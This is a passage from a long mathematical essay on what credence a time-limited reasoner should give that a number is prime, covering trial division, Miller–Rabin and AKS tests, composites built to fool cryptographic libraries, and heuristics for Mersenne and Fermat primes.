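So far, the target has depended on which checks the reasoner has made. The 2024 paper likewise describes an estimate as belonging to an observer who has done only the computations in Π. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The sum is 78, but 90 (20 × 4.5) is the right guess for an observer who hasn't calculated any of the digits. Learning that the first of these digits is 5 changes the best guess to 90.5, and calculating all twenty changes it to 78.

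A bettor who has looked only at the last digit of 442,539 has ruled out 2 and 5 as factors, so her credence that it is prime should be 19.2 per cent. But its digits sum to 27, so it is divisible by 3, and she could have found this out in a few seconds. If she had ten seconds and didn't use them, 19.2 per cent seems a poor answer. Judging her only by the checks she made would also give full marks to someone who refuses to look at the number at all and says 7.7 per cent every time.

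If the target reflected every check that the bettor could have made in ten seconds, it would be 0 for every composite six-digit number. Each of these numbers has a prime factor below 1,000, and a single division by that factor, which might fit into ten seconds, would show that the number is composite. For example, 510,511 is divisible by 19. But the bettor had no way of knowing that she should try 19 instead of 17 or 23, so meeting this target would again require omniscience about these numbers.

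She must therefore be able to choose her plan of checks without knowing the answer. With the Brier score, dividing by p improves her expected average by dc/(p − 1), where c is her credence before the check, so she should start with the smallest primes. Suppose she can rule out 2, 3 and 5 at sight and needs three seconds each for 7, 11 and 13. This plan takes her to 40 per cent for both 442,537 and 510,511, although the second number is composite. She can decide when to stop using I. J. Good's theorem, which Pettigrew uses to answer the charge of laziness, but the answer depends on the bet. If she wins $10 for correctly calling a number near 442,537 prime or composite, and can try only the primes up to 29, the checks don't raise her expected winnings, because she will call it composite whatever the results. If she has to state a probability and is scored by a Brier penalty, every check improves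 her expected score.

Even a good plan can mislead her if someone else chooses which results she hears. Suppose the seller of a ticket on 510,511 gives her a list of primes that he has tried and truthfully says that none of them divides it. The list contains every prime below 100 except 19 and 97, but he doesn't mention that he left those out. If she multiplies her probability by p/(p − 1) for each prime p on the list, she reaches about 59 per cent for a number that equals 19 × 97 × 277. Christiano and colleagues found that selected arguments can mislead a heuristic estimator in this way even when every argument is valid. She would have to consider how he chose the list and treat the omission of 19 as evidence that it divides the number.

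We can now separate two faults that a single score mixes together. Suppose a reasoner's checks leave a share s of the numbers near n, of which a share c are prime, and she gives each of these survivors a credence of x. Her average Brier score is

d(1 − c) + s(x − c)².

The first term is the loss from the checks that she didn't make, and the second is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the checks that she did make. Someone who tries 2, 3 and 5 but uses the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm gives the numbers that pass a probability of 66 per cent instead of 29, and scores 0.055 + 0.038 = 0.092 after rounding. That is worse than the 0.071 scored by someone who makes no checks and gives every number 7.7 per cent.

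The reasoner should base her credence on the checks she has made, because any other credence would give her a worse expected score. To judge whether she used her ten seconds well, we should compare her credence with the one she would have reached by following the best plan available to her. That credence is the target for "a person with ten seconds", and someone who idles can fall short of it while being perfectly calibrated.

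The time limit alone does not determine that plan, which also depends on what she knows how to do. Given ten seconds with 435,599, someone who divides by small primes might reach a probability of 40 per cent, while someone who habitually looks for nearby squares might notice that the number is 660² − 1, which equals 659 × 661, and give a probability of 0.

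## A number that has passed a randomised primality test

Dividing by small primes helps much less with the very large numbers that cryptography uses. A random 1024-bit number has about 308 digits, and about 1 in 710 such numbers is prime. If the bettor's computer divides one of them by all 78,498 primes below a million and finds no factor, her credence rises only from 0.14 per cent to 3.5 per cent. She can learn far more from a test that doesn't look for factors.

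### Testing without dividing

In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat found that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. To test n, the bettor picks a smaller number a, called the base, and finds the remainder when a^(n−1) is divided by n. If the remainder is not 1, n is composite.

She computes the power by repeated squaring and keeps only the remainder at each step, so she never writes out the enormous power in full. For 510,511 with base 2, this takes 18 squarings and leaves a remainder of 266,201. So 510,511 is composite and her credence drops to 0, although she doesn't know any of its factors.

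Some composites pass the test. The smallest to pass with base 2 is 341 = 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, and so does 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴. With base 3 the remainder is 56, which shows that 341 is composite. But changing the base doesn't always help, because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes with every base that shares no prime factor with it. Number theorists call such composites Carmichael numbers.

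The Miller–Rabin test closes this gap by using another property of primes. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime p, then p divides (x − 1)(x + 1). Since p is prime, it must divide one of these factors, so x leaves a remainder of 1 or p − 1. The test runs as follows.

1. Write n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd.
2. Find the remainder of a^d on division by n. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes.
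3. Otherwise square the remainder up to e − 1 times, reducing it each time. If n − 1 appears, n passes.
4. If n − 1 never appears, n is composite.

For 341, n − 1 is 4 × 85. Dividing 2⁸⁵ by 341 leaves a remainder of 32, and squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, the test shows that 341 is composite. It also shows that 561 is composite, with successive remainders of 263, 166, 67 and 1.

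The smallest composite that passes with base 2 is 2,047, or 23 × 89. Here n − 1 is 2 × 1,023, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047. Since 1,023 is a multiple of 11, 2¹⁰²³ also leaves 1, and 2,047 passes at step 2. With base 3 the remainder is 1,565, so it fails. In the terminology of *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW Primality Test*, a number that passes is a strong probable prime to that base, and a composite that passes is a strong pseudoprime.

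Michael Rabin proposed choosing the base at random. An odd composite n passes with at most a quarter of the bases from 1 to n − 1, so it has at most a 1/4 chance of passing one round with a fresh random base, and at most a (1/4)^t chance of passing t rounds. Some composites come close to this limit. For example, 497,503, which is 499 × 997, passes with 124,002 of its 497,502 bases, or 24.9 per cent. Others pass far less often, such as 510,511, which passes with only 54 of its 510,510 bases.

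### What a pass says about the number

The 1/4 limits the chance that a composite passes one round. The bettor needs a different probability, the chance that a number which passed is composite, so the limit does not by itself show that such a number is at least 75 per cent likely to be prime.

Suppose her computer picks odd 1024-bit numbers at random. About 1 in 355 of them is prime, so her prior credence is 0.28 per cent. In a batch of 355,000, about 1,000 are prime, and all of these pass. The other 354,000 are composite, and the bound allows up to a quarter of them, 88,500, to pass as well. The bound therefore guarantees only that about 1.1 per cent of the numbers that pass (1,000 of 89,500) are prime.

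Each further round multiplies the guaranteed odds by four. The guarantee reaches 74 per cent after five rounds and 99.97 per cent after ten. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) derives a general upper bound of (ln n − 1)/4^t on the chance that n is composite after t passes, without assuming that n is odd. For a 1024-bit number, this bound is greater than 1, and so useless, for the first four rounds.

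Software often aims for an error probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Prime and Prejudice* that it takes 40 rounds for the quarter bound to bring a composite's chance of passing down to that level. The same argument gives 45 rounds if the target is instead the probability that a random odd 1024-bit number is composite after it has passed.

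However, the quarter bound only implies that her credence should be at least 1.1 per cent. To choose a specific credence, she has to know how often typical composites pass the test.

### The average composite

Composites like 497,503 are very rare. 497,503 has the form p(2p − 1), with both factors prime, so it is determined by p, which has only half as many digits. Fewer than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 1024-bit numbers have this form. Other composites also pass with many bases, but a randomly chosen number is extremely unlikely to be one of them.

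Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, turned this into a theorem. They studied a procedure that draws random odd k-bit numbers, tests each with random bases and outputs the first one to pass. For a single round, the chance that the output is composite is below

k² · 4^(2−√k).

At k = 1024, √k is 32, so the bound is 2²⁰ × 4⁻³⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. After one pass, the bettor should be more than 99.9999999999 per cent sure that her number is prime. The calculation that gave 1.1 per cent used the same prior and test result, but it assumed that every composite was as likely to pass as 497,503. The theorem implies that random odd composites of this size pass, on average, with fewer than 3 bases in 10¹⁵.

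A follow-up, *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, proves that a random odd candidate of any size from two bits up has at most a (1/4)^t chance of being composite after t passes. So the person who said 75 per cent was partly right. After one pass, a random candidate does have at most a 1/4 chance of being composite, but this doesn't follow from the quarter bound alone.

The formula is very weak for smaller numbers. At k = 64 it equals 64² × 4⁻⁶, which is exactly 1, so it gives no information. For numbers below 2⁶⁴, however, a complete count is available. Jan Feitsma computed all 118,968,378 composites in that range that pass Fermat's test with base 2, and Feitsma and Galway published them in *Tables of pseudoprimes and related data*. Greathouse (2005), in *Number of base-2 strong pseudoprimes (A001262) less than 2^n*, used Feitsma's calculations to count those that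 also pass Miller–Rabin with base 2, and found 31,894,014. Interpolating between the counts in *Number of primes less than n·10^19*, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives about 4.26 × 10¹⁷ primes below 2⁶⁴. A number drawn at random from that range that passes Miller–Rabin with base 2 is therefore composite only about once in 13 billion times.

A pass is slightly less reliable for smaller numbers. Below 2²⁰ (just over a million), 49 composites pass with base 2, along with about 82,000 primes. If 442,537 passes and the bettor knows nothing else about it, her credence that it is prime should be about 99.94 per cent. Finding that no prime below 100 divides it would have left her at about 63 per cent.

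The strong Lucas test, which checks a different property of primes, shows how much these probability estimates depend on which error bounds have been proved. A composite has at most a 4/15 chance of passing each round. According to *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023), programmers had long used the test, but no average-case bound existed before this paper. Until then, anyone who wanted a proven error rate for the test on random numbers had to use the worst-case bound of 4/15 per round.

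### When someone chose the number to pass

The average-case theorem assumes that the candidate came from a random draw. This assumption can fail when devices exchange secret keys over a network, because a device sometimes receives a supposedly prime number from the other side. An attacker who supplies a suitable composite instead may be able to read the messages, and would deliberately look for composites that a random draw almost never finds.

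Albrecht and colleagues examined how widely used cryptographic libraries handled numbers an attacker might supply. OpenSSL chose its number of rounds from average-case bounds, which call for fewer rounds as numbers get larger. Its documented error probability was below 2⁻⁸⁰, but the researchers built 2048-bit composites that it declared prime 1 time in 16, which is (1/4)², the highest error rate possible with two rounds. An attacker who can try again after each rejection needs 16 attempts on average.

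Some other libraries used predictable bases and so always accepted the researchers' composites. The quarter bound applies only when the bases are random. If an attacker knows which bases a program will use, he can search for a composite that passes with all of them, and more rounds with those bases will not reveal that it is composite.

Suppose a 2048-bit number has passed two rounds with random bases. If the bettor's own computer drew the number at random, the chance that it is composite is below 2⁻⁸⁰. Suppose instead that it came from a supplier, and that 999 suppliers in 1,000 send primes while the other sends a composite that passes each round with probability 1/4. The chance that the number is composite is then about 1 in 16,000. If the bettor knows that this supplier never sends primes, her credence that the number is prime should be 0 however many rounds it passes.

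For the sealed envelope, the choice of n only had to be independent of whether n was prime. Here she also needs it to be independent of how n behaves under the test. A supplier could send primes exactly as often as random drawing would and still ruin her calibration by sending only composites that pass the test unusually often. If 2 in 1,420 of his numbers were prime and every composite passed each round a quarter of the time, a number that had passed two rounds would have only a 2.2 per cent chance of being prime.

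After hearing from Albrecht and colleagues, several maintainers replaced fixed bases with unpredictable ones, ran more rounds or added a Lucas test. Others had made no change when the paper appeared. OpenSSL's defaults at first remained weak against numbers chosen by an attacker. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, then proposed a test that is correct with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ for every input, including such numbers. Sixty-four rounds with random bases are enough for that. OpenSSL adopted the design for version 3.0, and Roeckx (2019), in *[openssl] master update*, records that the new function was added to its code and the old ones were deprecated.

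The new guarantee still concerns the chance that the test errs on a given number, so she still needs a prior to turn it into a credence. But with an error probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, the prior hardly matters unless she is almost certain that the supplier is dishonest. In the example with one dishonest supplier in 1,000, the chance that a number is composite after passing the test falls from 1 in 16,000 to less than 1 in 10⁴¹.

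Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with base 2 and a Lucas test. Nobody has found a composite that passes it or proved that none exists. For a large number from a stranger, no theorem gives the bettor an error rate to use in Bayes' rule, so her credence has to rest on capable people's failure to find a counterexample. That seems good evidence, but it doesn't support an error probability like 2⁻¹²⁸.

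### When only 0 or 1 will do

Failing a single round proves that a number is composite, so the bettor's credence should drop to 0. Passing any number of rounds does not normally prove that a number is prime, but it can for numbers small enough to have been searched exhaustively. The smallest composite that passes Miller–Rabin with both base 2 and base 3 is 1,373,653. Anyone who knows this can use those two rounds to determine whether any odd six-digit number is prime, and should give 442,537 a credence of 1 when it passes both. Someone who runs the same two rounds without knowing the search result should give it a credence slightly below 1.

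How far she can rely on such a search depends on how well others have checked it. Greathouse (2010), in *Improvement to BPSW_isprime_small*, reports that two people verified Feitsma's table using his algorithm but their own code, and that no number in it passes Baillie–PSW. Gimeno (2018), in *New code for primality testing*, objects that the two confirmations of the Baillie–PSW result used the same table, so they are not independent. Both could be wrong if the table has an omission.

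Gary Miller's original version of the test was meant to give certainty for numbers of every size. *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026) recounts that it was deterministic but relied on the unproved extended Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², so trying every base up to that limit settles whether n is prime. For a 1024-bit number, that means about a million bases. A reasoner who knows this, and whose number has passed for all of them, should be at least as confident that the number is prime as she is in the hypothesis.

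That confidence may have risen recently. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalization that Miller's test relies on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof's 17 million lines passed four separate machine checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the communities that maintain the proof-checking software and its library endorsed the proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. If the proof is correct, Miller's test no longer depends on an unproven assumption.

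An unconditional method already existed. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS algorithm, which settles whether any number is prime in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its number of digits. It starts from an equation between polynomials. For a base a that has no factor in common with n, the coefficients of

(X + a)^n and X^n + a

leave the same remainders on division by n exactly when n is prime. For example, (X + 1)⁵ is X⁵ + 5X⁴ + 10X³ + 10X² + 5X + 1, and every middle coefficient is a multiple of 5. In (X + 1)⁴ the middle coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Setting X to 0 turns the equation into a form of Fermat's test, so AKS amounts to a version of that test that no composite can pass.

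Checking the equation directly would take longer than trial division, because (X + a)^n has n + 1 coefficients. AKS instead divides both sides by X^r − 1 and compares the remainders, which have at most r coefficients. Some composites could pass this weaker comparison for one value of a. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that, for a suitable and fairly small r, a number that has no small factors and passes for every a up to a modest limit must be a prime or a power of a prime. The algorithm checks for small factors and perfect powers separately.

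The guarantee takes a lot of computation. For 442,537, AKS would have to compare polynomials with more than 350 coefficients for at least 351 values of a, whereas trial division needs 121 divisions. AKS is faster than trial division for large numbers, but Albrecht and colleagues describe deterministic tests as slow and little used in practice.

A reasoner whose only limit is polynomial time, such as a trader in *Logical Induction*, should give every number a credence of 0 or 1, because she can run AKS on it. Someone with ten seconds may not have time to finish AKS, so intermediate credences can still be reasonable for her. Polynomial time describes only how the running time grows as numbers get longer, so it doesn't limit the time spent on any single number. To know what credence to expect from someone for a particular number, we need her limit in seconds or steps.

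Once a complete method has finished and the bettor trusts the result, the only credence she can defend is 0 or 1. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a fault in the program or the machine made it report "prime" for a composite, her credence should be one billionth below 1. That doubt is about the machine, and the ordinary rules of probability can handle it. A slow AKS run might even leave her with more doubt than 64 quick Miller–Rabin rounds, because a longer computation has more chances for a fault to occur.

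## Mersenne and Fermat numbers

In 1644 Marin Mersenne claimed to know every exponent p up to 257 for which 2^p − 1 is prime. Wolfram's *Mersenne Primes and the Lucas–Lehmer Test* (2016) gives his list as 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 31, 67, 127 and 257. He was wrong to include 67 and 257, and he left out 61, 89 and 107. The mistake about 67, which Gaifman treats as a false belief that did little harm, lasted more than two centuries. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, using a test that reveals no factors. As a lecture from the University of Connecticut (2018) recounts, Frank Nelson Cole found the factors in 1903, after what he described as three years of Sundays:

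2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Someone in Mersenne's position should have given "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" a probability above 2.2 per cent. That figure is the density of primes among all integers near 1.5 × 10²⁰, calculated as 1 divided by the number's natural logarithm, 46.4. Most of those integers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and one can tell from the formula alone that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not.

### Which primes can divide 2^p − 1

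Suppose p is an odd prime and a prime q divides 2^p − 1. Then 2^p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by q. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in a cycle whose length must divide p. Since p is prime and the cycle has more than one step, its length is p. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^(q−1) also leaves a remainder of 1, so p divides q − 1. Since q − 1 is even and p is odd, q = 2kp + 1 for some whole number k.

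A factor q must also be one more or one less than a multiple of 8. Since 2^p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by q, 2^(p+1) leaves a remainder of 2, and it is a perfect square because p + 1 is even. By a classical theorem, a square can leave a remainder of 2 only for such q. The factors of 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 meet both conditions, since 23 = 2 × 11 + 1 = 3 × 8 − 1 and 89 = 8 × 11 + 1.

If p leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, the smallest number that meets both conditions is 2p + 1. If p leaves 1, it is 6p + 1. So no prime below ap divides 2^p − 1, where a is 2 or 6, and the reasoner knows this without dividing. PrimePages' *Heuristics Model for the Distribution of Mersennes* starts from the density for the number's size, 1/(p ln 2), and multiplies it by r/(r − 1) for every prime r below ap, just as a person would after trial division. The multipliers come to about e^γ ln(ap), so the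 credence is

e^γ ln(ap) / (p ln 2).

Wagstaff's *Divisors of Mersenne numbers* (1983) supports the same estimate with a different argument. For p = 67, a is 2, so the formula gives 1.781 × 4.90 ÷ 46.4, or about 19 per cent.

The reasoner doesn't need to adjust for primes above ap, because two effects cancel there. Most of these primes can't divide 2^p − 1, but those that can do so unusually often. A prime q = 2kp + 1 that meets both conditions divides 2^p − 1 with a chance of about 1/k, compared with 1/q for an ordinary number the size of 2^p − 1. When k is 1, q always divides 2^p − 1, by a theorem stated in PrimePages' *Mersenne Primes*. Only about 1 prime in 2p meets both conditions, and 1/k is about 2p/q, so the average chance over all primes near q is back to 1/q.

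A reasoner who lists the candidate divisors for p = 67 can improve on 19 per cent. The first five numbers that meet both conditions are 135, 537, 671, 1,073 and 1,207, all of them composite. The first prime on the list is 1,609, so no smaller prime can divide 2⁶⁷ − 1, and the same reasoning with 1,609 in place of ap gives 28 per cent. She would have to try about 80,000 more primes on the list to find a factor and lower the probability to 0.

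### The formula against the record

Mersenne was right about every exponent up to 31. We can read the rest of his list as credences of 0 and 1 and score them on the 44 prime exponents from 37 to 257. Four of these exponents (61, 89, 107 and 127) give primes.

| Forecast | Primes expected | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne's list | 3 | 0.114 | infinite |
| Size alone | 0.6 | 0.088 | 0.39 |
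| Wagstaff's formula | 6.2 | 0.086 | 0.31 |

Mersenne ranks last because he was certain and wrong five times. The other two forecasts have similar Brier scores, since both give low probabilities to events that mostly don't happen. Their log scores differ clearly, because the log score heavily penalizes the size-based forecast for giving about 1 or 2 per cent to numbers that turned out to be prime.

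Wagstaff knew these results when he wrote, so later discoveries are a fairer test. Searchers found every known exponent above 100,000 after his paper appeared. For exponents between 100,000 and 140 million, the credences from size alone add up to 0.7 primes, and Wagstaff's add up to about 20. Wagstaff's table in *Two Mersenne Prime Conjectures* lists 24. A count that averages 20 would typically vary by four or five, so 24 is consistent with his formula, while the estimate from size alone is too low by a factor of more than 30.

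The formula also implies that an average of about e^γ, or 1.78, Mersenne primes appear each time the exponent doubles. In *FAQ*, Caldwell counted the known exponents in 27 successive doublings. Three doublings contained none, eight contained one, eight contained two, six contained three, and two contained four or more. If the primes fell independently at the average rate, the expected counts would be 4.5, 8.1, 7.2, 4.3 and 2.9, and a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would occur about 82 per cent of the time.

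### The odds that volunteers see

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) assigns these exponents to volunteers, whose computers test them. In October 2024 it announced its latest discovery, 2^136,279,841 − 1, a prime of 41,024,320 digits and the 52nd known Mersenne prime (GIMPS 2024). According to the GIMPS front page in March 2026, the total was still 52, and volunteers had tested every exponent below 139,760,749 at least once.

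Before running the full test, a volunteer's computer looks for small factors. If it finds none up to 2^b, the reasoning behind Wagstaff's formula gives a credence of 1.781b/p. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* uses nearly the same expression, (b − 1)/(0.577p). For an exponent of 10,000,139 with no factor below 2⁶⁴, GIMPS calculates a chance of 1 in 91,623, while 1.781b/p gives 1 in 88,000. GIMPS uses Euler's constant γ, 0.577, where the derivation requires e^−γ, 0.561. This may be a mistake, but it changes the odds by only 3 per cent, and GIMPS notes that nobody has proved such formulas.

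For the record prime, size alone gives a credence of 1 in 94 million. Wagstaff's formula gives 1 in 2.6 million. Ruling out factors up to 2⁷³, the limit GIMPS sets for exponents of that size, raises this to about 1 in 1 million.

Good estimates can look inconsistent when their sources don't state which of these stages they apply to. GIMPS's *The Mersenne Newsletter, issue #1* (1996) gave odds of 1 in 11,000 for exponents near 1.2 million. Joel Armengaud, who found the 35th Mersenne prime that year with the exponent 1,398,269, said that its chance of being prime had been 1 in 35,000, according to Plus' *discovering new primes*. The slightly larger exponent can't account for a threefold difference. Wagstaff's formula gives 1 in 34,000 for Armengaud's number before any search for factors, and 1 in 13,000 for a number that size with no factor below 2⁶⁰. His figure therefore fits an estimate based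 on the exponent alone, while the newsletter's fits one made after a search for small factors.

GIMPS uses credences of this kind to decide how long to look for factors. It estimates from past results that the chance of finding a factor between 2^x and 2^(x+1) is about 1/x, the same as for ordinary integers. At x = 73, searching the next range is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1/73 of the computer time needed for a full test. This applies Good's theorem about the value of information, with computer time in place of money.

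### Fermat numbers

The nth Fermat number is Fₙ = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime. Fermat conjectured that the rest are too, though Scientific American's *Extrapolation Gone Wrong* notes that he never claimed a proof. In 1732 Leonhard Euler factored F₅ = 4,294,967,297 as 641 × 6,700,417. Mathematicians have since shown that F₆ to F₃₂ and many larger Fermat numbers are also composite.

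F₃₃ is the smallest Fermat number not known to be prime or composite. It has 2,585,827,973 digits (Cook, 2018, *Searching for Fermat primes*). Théophile Pépin's test would settle the question, since Fₙ is prime exactly when 3 raised to the power (Fₙ − 1)/2 leaves a remainder of Fₙ − 1 on division by Fₙ. For F₃₃ this takes 2³³ − 1 squarings, about 63 times as many as for the record Mersenne prime, on numbers 63 times as long. Finding a factor would prove F₃₃ composite much sooner. Collectors at FermatSearch had counted 373 factors of Fermat numbers by January 2025, but PrimePages' *Fermat Divisors* still listed F₃₃ as undecided in May 2026.

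The density of primes near Fₙ is about 1/(2^n ln 2) and halves each time n increases by 1. The expected number of Fermat primes from n = 33 onwards is the sum of these densities, 1/(2³² ln 2), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright used a sum of this kind to suggest that there are only finitely many Fermat primes. The same sum for Mersenne numbers grows without limit, so an estimate based on size alone gives infinitely many Mersenne primes (PrimePages, *heuristic argument*).

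Size alone did badly on Mersenne numbers because it ignored the form of their factors, and Fermat numbers have restricted factors too. Lucas proved that every prime factor of Fₙ, for n of at least 2, has the form k × 2^(n+2) + 1. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, try to take this into account. They consider numbers close to Fₙ whose prime factors all have Lucas's form, and argue that almost all of these are primes that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 2^(n+2). Fₙ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by the larger number 2^(2n). They count the primes that do so and divide by the first count. If primes are spread evenly among the possible remainders, the ratio is

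2^(n+2) / 2^(2n) = 4/2^n.

From n = 33 onwards these terms add up to 1/2³⁰, slightly under one in a billion. To justify the even spread, Boklan and Conway assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis and what they call the Uniformity Conceit, the principle that whatever holds for almost all remainders very probably holds for a particular one unless there is a good reason it shouldn't.

The ratio does not seem to be the probability Boklan and Conway want. Fₙ meets both conditions, so its reference class should contain only numbers that meet both. They apply the stricter condition to the primes in the numerator but not to the numbers in the denominator, so the ratio mostly measures how much stricter that condition is than the other. With 2^(3n) in place of 2^(2n), the same calculation would give 4/2^(2n). In a footnote, they concede that a larger choice lowers the bound, but they reject it because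 it would require a wider interval around Fₙ.

The argument used for Mersenne numbers gives a higher figure. No prime below 2^(n+2) can divide Fₙ. Above that point, only primes of a restricted form can divide it, but each of these is more likely to do so, and the two effects cancel as they did for Mersenne numbers. The probability that Fₙ is prime is then e^γ(n + 2)/2^n, or about 1 in 140 million for F₃₃ and 1 in 67 million for all Fermat numbers from F₃₃ on together. Boklan and Conway mention an estimate of this type but call it loose. It seems the better guide, though, because its extra factor of n + 2 corresponds to the ln(ap) in Wagstaff's formula, which the known Mersenne primes strongly support.

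The two approaches also give different predictions for infinite families of Mersenne numbers. Boklan and Conway conjecture that 2^p − 1 is prime for only finitely many twin primes p (primes that differ by two from another prime). They give each of these numbers a chance of roughly 1/p of being prime, and these chances have a finite sum over all twin primes. Wagstaff's formula gives a chance of roughly (ln p)/p. If twin primes are as common as Hardy and Littlewood conjectured, the sum of those chances grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

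### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics is hard to follow here, because narrow classes contain few settled cases. Ten prime exponents lie between 50 and 100, and two of them, 61 and 89, give Mersenne primes. That suggests a probability of 20 per cent for 2⁶⁷ − 1, close to Wagstaff's 19, but with only ten cases the figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points. Mersenne could not have calculated it, because most of the ten cases were still unsettled in his time.

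Data from larger exponents are also too sparse to correct Wagstaff's formula. Of the roughly 3.6 million prime exponents between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, three are known to give Mersenne primes, and the formula predicts 1.9. Splitting the exponents by their remainder on division by 4 leads to the same problem. Of the 44 known Mersenne exponents above 31, 29 leave a remainder of 1, while the formula predicts about 23. A reasoner who trusted this count would raise her credence for such exponents by about a quarter, but chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly once in 15 tries.

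The reasoner has to get her frequencies from theory, which can supply them for very narrow classes. If p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 2p + 1 is also prime, then 2p + 1 divides 2^p − 1. For p above 3, the share of primes among these numbers 2^p − 1 is therefore exactly 0. The rule works well here, and checking that 2p + 1 is prime replaces a much larger test of 2^p − 1.

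A reference class can also be narrow and have well-understood statistics, yet give a poor estimate. For a prime p in the millions, consider the numbers near 2^p whose prime factors all have the form 2kp + 1. Nearly all of them are prime, because a number rarely has two such factors by chance. Since 2^p − 1 belongs to this class, a reasoner who relied on the class's frequency of primes would give it a credence close to 1. Yet 2^p − 1 is prime for only about 1 in 150,000 of the prime exponents that GIMPS has tested.

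<br>

An ordinary number belongs to that class only if none of a vast number of possible factors divides it, and hardly any composite meets that condition. The formula 2^p − 1 always gives a member of the class, whether prime or composite, so membership is much weaker evidence that such a number is prime. As with the dishonest supplier of primes, the reasoner has to consider both how the number came to be in the class and how many members are prime.

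### Five early successes

Five of the 33 Fermat numbers from F₀ to F₃₂ are prime. Weighting them equally would suggest a credence of 15 per cent for F₃₃, which is millions of times higher than any of the heuristic estimates. Fermat, who knew only the first five to be prime, might have thought a credence far above 15 per cent was justified for F₅.

One reason to discount the run is that anyone who tries enough formulas will find some that start well, and people notice those. *Conjecture* (2024) lists several others. The formula 2^(2^n) + 93 gives primes for every n from 1 to 6. So does 3^n + 2^(n+1), but at n = 7 it gives 2,443 = 7 × 349.

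The more important reason is that the early Fermat numbers had almost no chance of being composite. If F₃ = 257 were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than 16, but any factor of Lucas's form is at least 33. The same argument covers F₂, and F₀ and F₁ are too small to be odd composites. For F₄ the limit is 256, and the only prime of the right form below it is 193. A prime of that form divides Fₙ with probability about 1/(2k), and k is 3 for 193, so F₄ had about a 5 in 6 chance of being prime. For F₅ the first prime of the right form is 257, which is F₃ and cannot divide F₅ because no two Fermat numbers share a prime factor. The next is 641, which does divide F₅.

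The successes therefore hardly count against the heuristic. It implies an expected 0.9 further primes from F₅ onwards, and a probability of about 35 per cent that F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite.

They do bear on how literally she should take a figure like one in a billion. Suppose she gives a small prior credence to the rival idea that every Fermat number from F₄ on has the same unknown chance of being prime, and treats all values of that chance as equally likely. One prime followed by 28 composites favours the heuristic over this idea by about 260 to 1. But under the rival idea F₃₃ still has a 2 in 31 chance of being prime, so a prior credence of 1 per cent in it would add about 1 in 400,000 to her credence that F₃₃ is prime, far more than the heuristic's 1 in 140 million. To get down to Boklan and Conway's 4/2³³, or about 1 in 2 billion, she would have to start with a credence of less than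 1 in 500,000 in the rival idea. She has good reason to think it wrong, since larger numbers have more possible factors. But heuristics have failed before because of an overlooked algebraic identity, as the one for sums of two cubes did, and it is hard to be that sure that nothing similar is true of Fermat numbers.

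## A logical inductor facing statements about primes

So far the bettor has chosen each reference class herself and taken its frequency from a theorem or a heuristic. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to do both. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices and require that no fast program can make unlimited money by trading at those prices while risking only a limited sum. Under this requirement, the price of "n is prime" depends on how long n is and is rarely 1/ln n.

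### Prices, traders and proofs

The market has a share for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share and must buy or sell at that price. If it prices "510,511 is prime" at 8 cents, it gives that sentence a probability of 0.08.

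A deductive process supplies the market with proved sentences. Each day it outputs a finite list that includes every sentence from earlier lists. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

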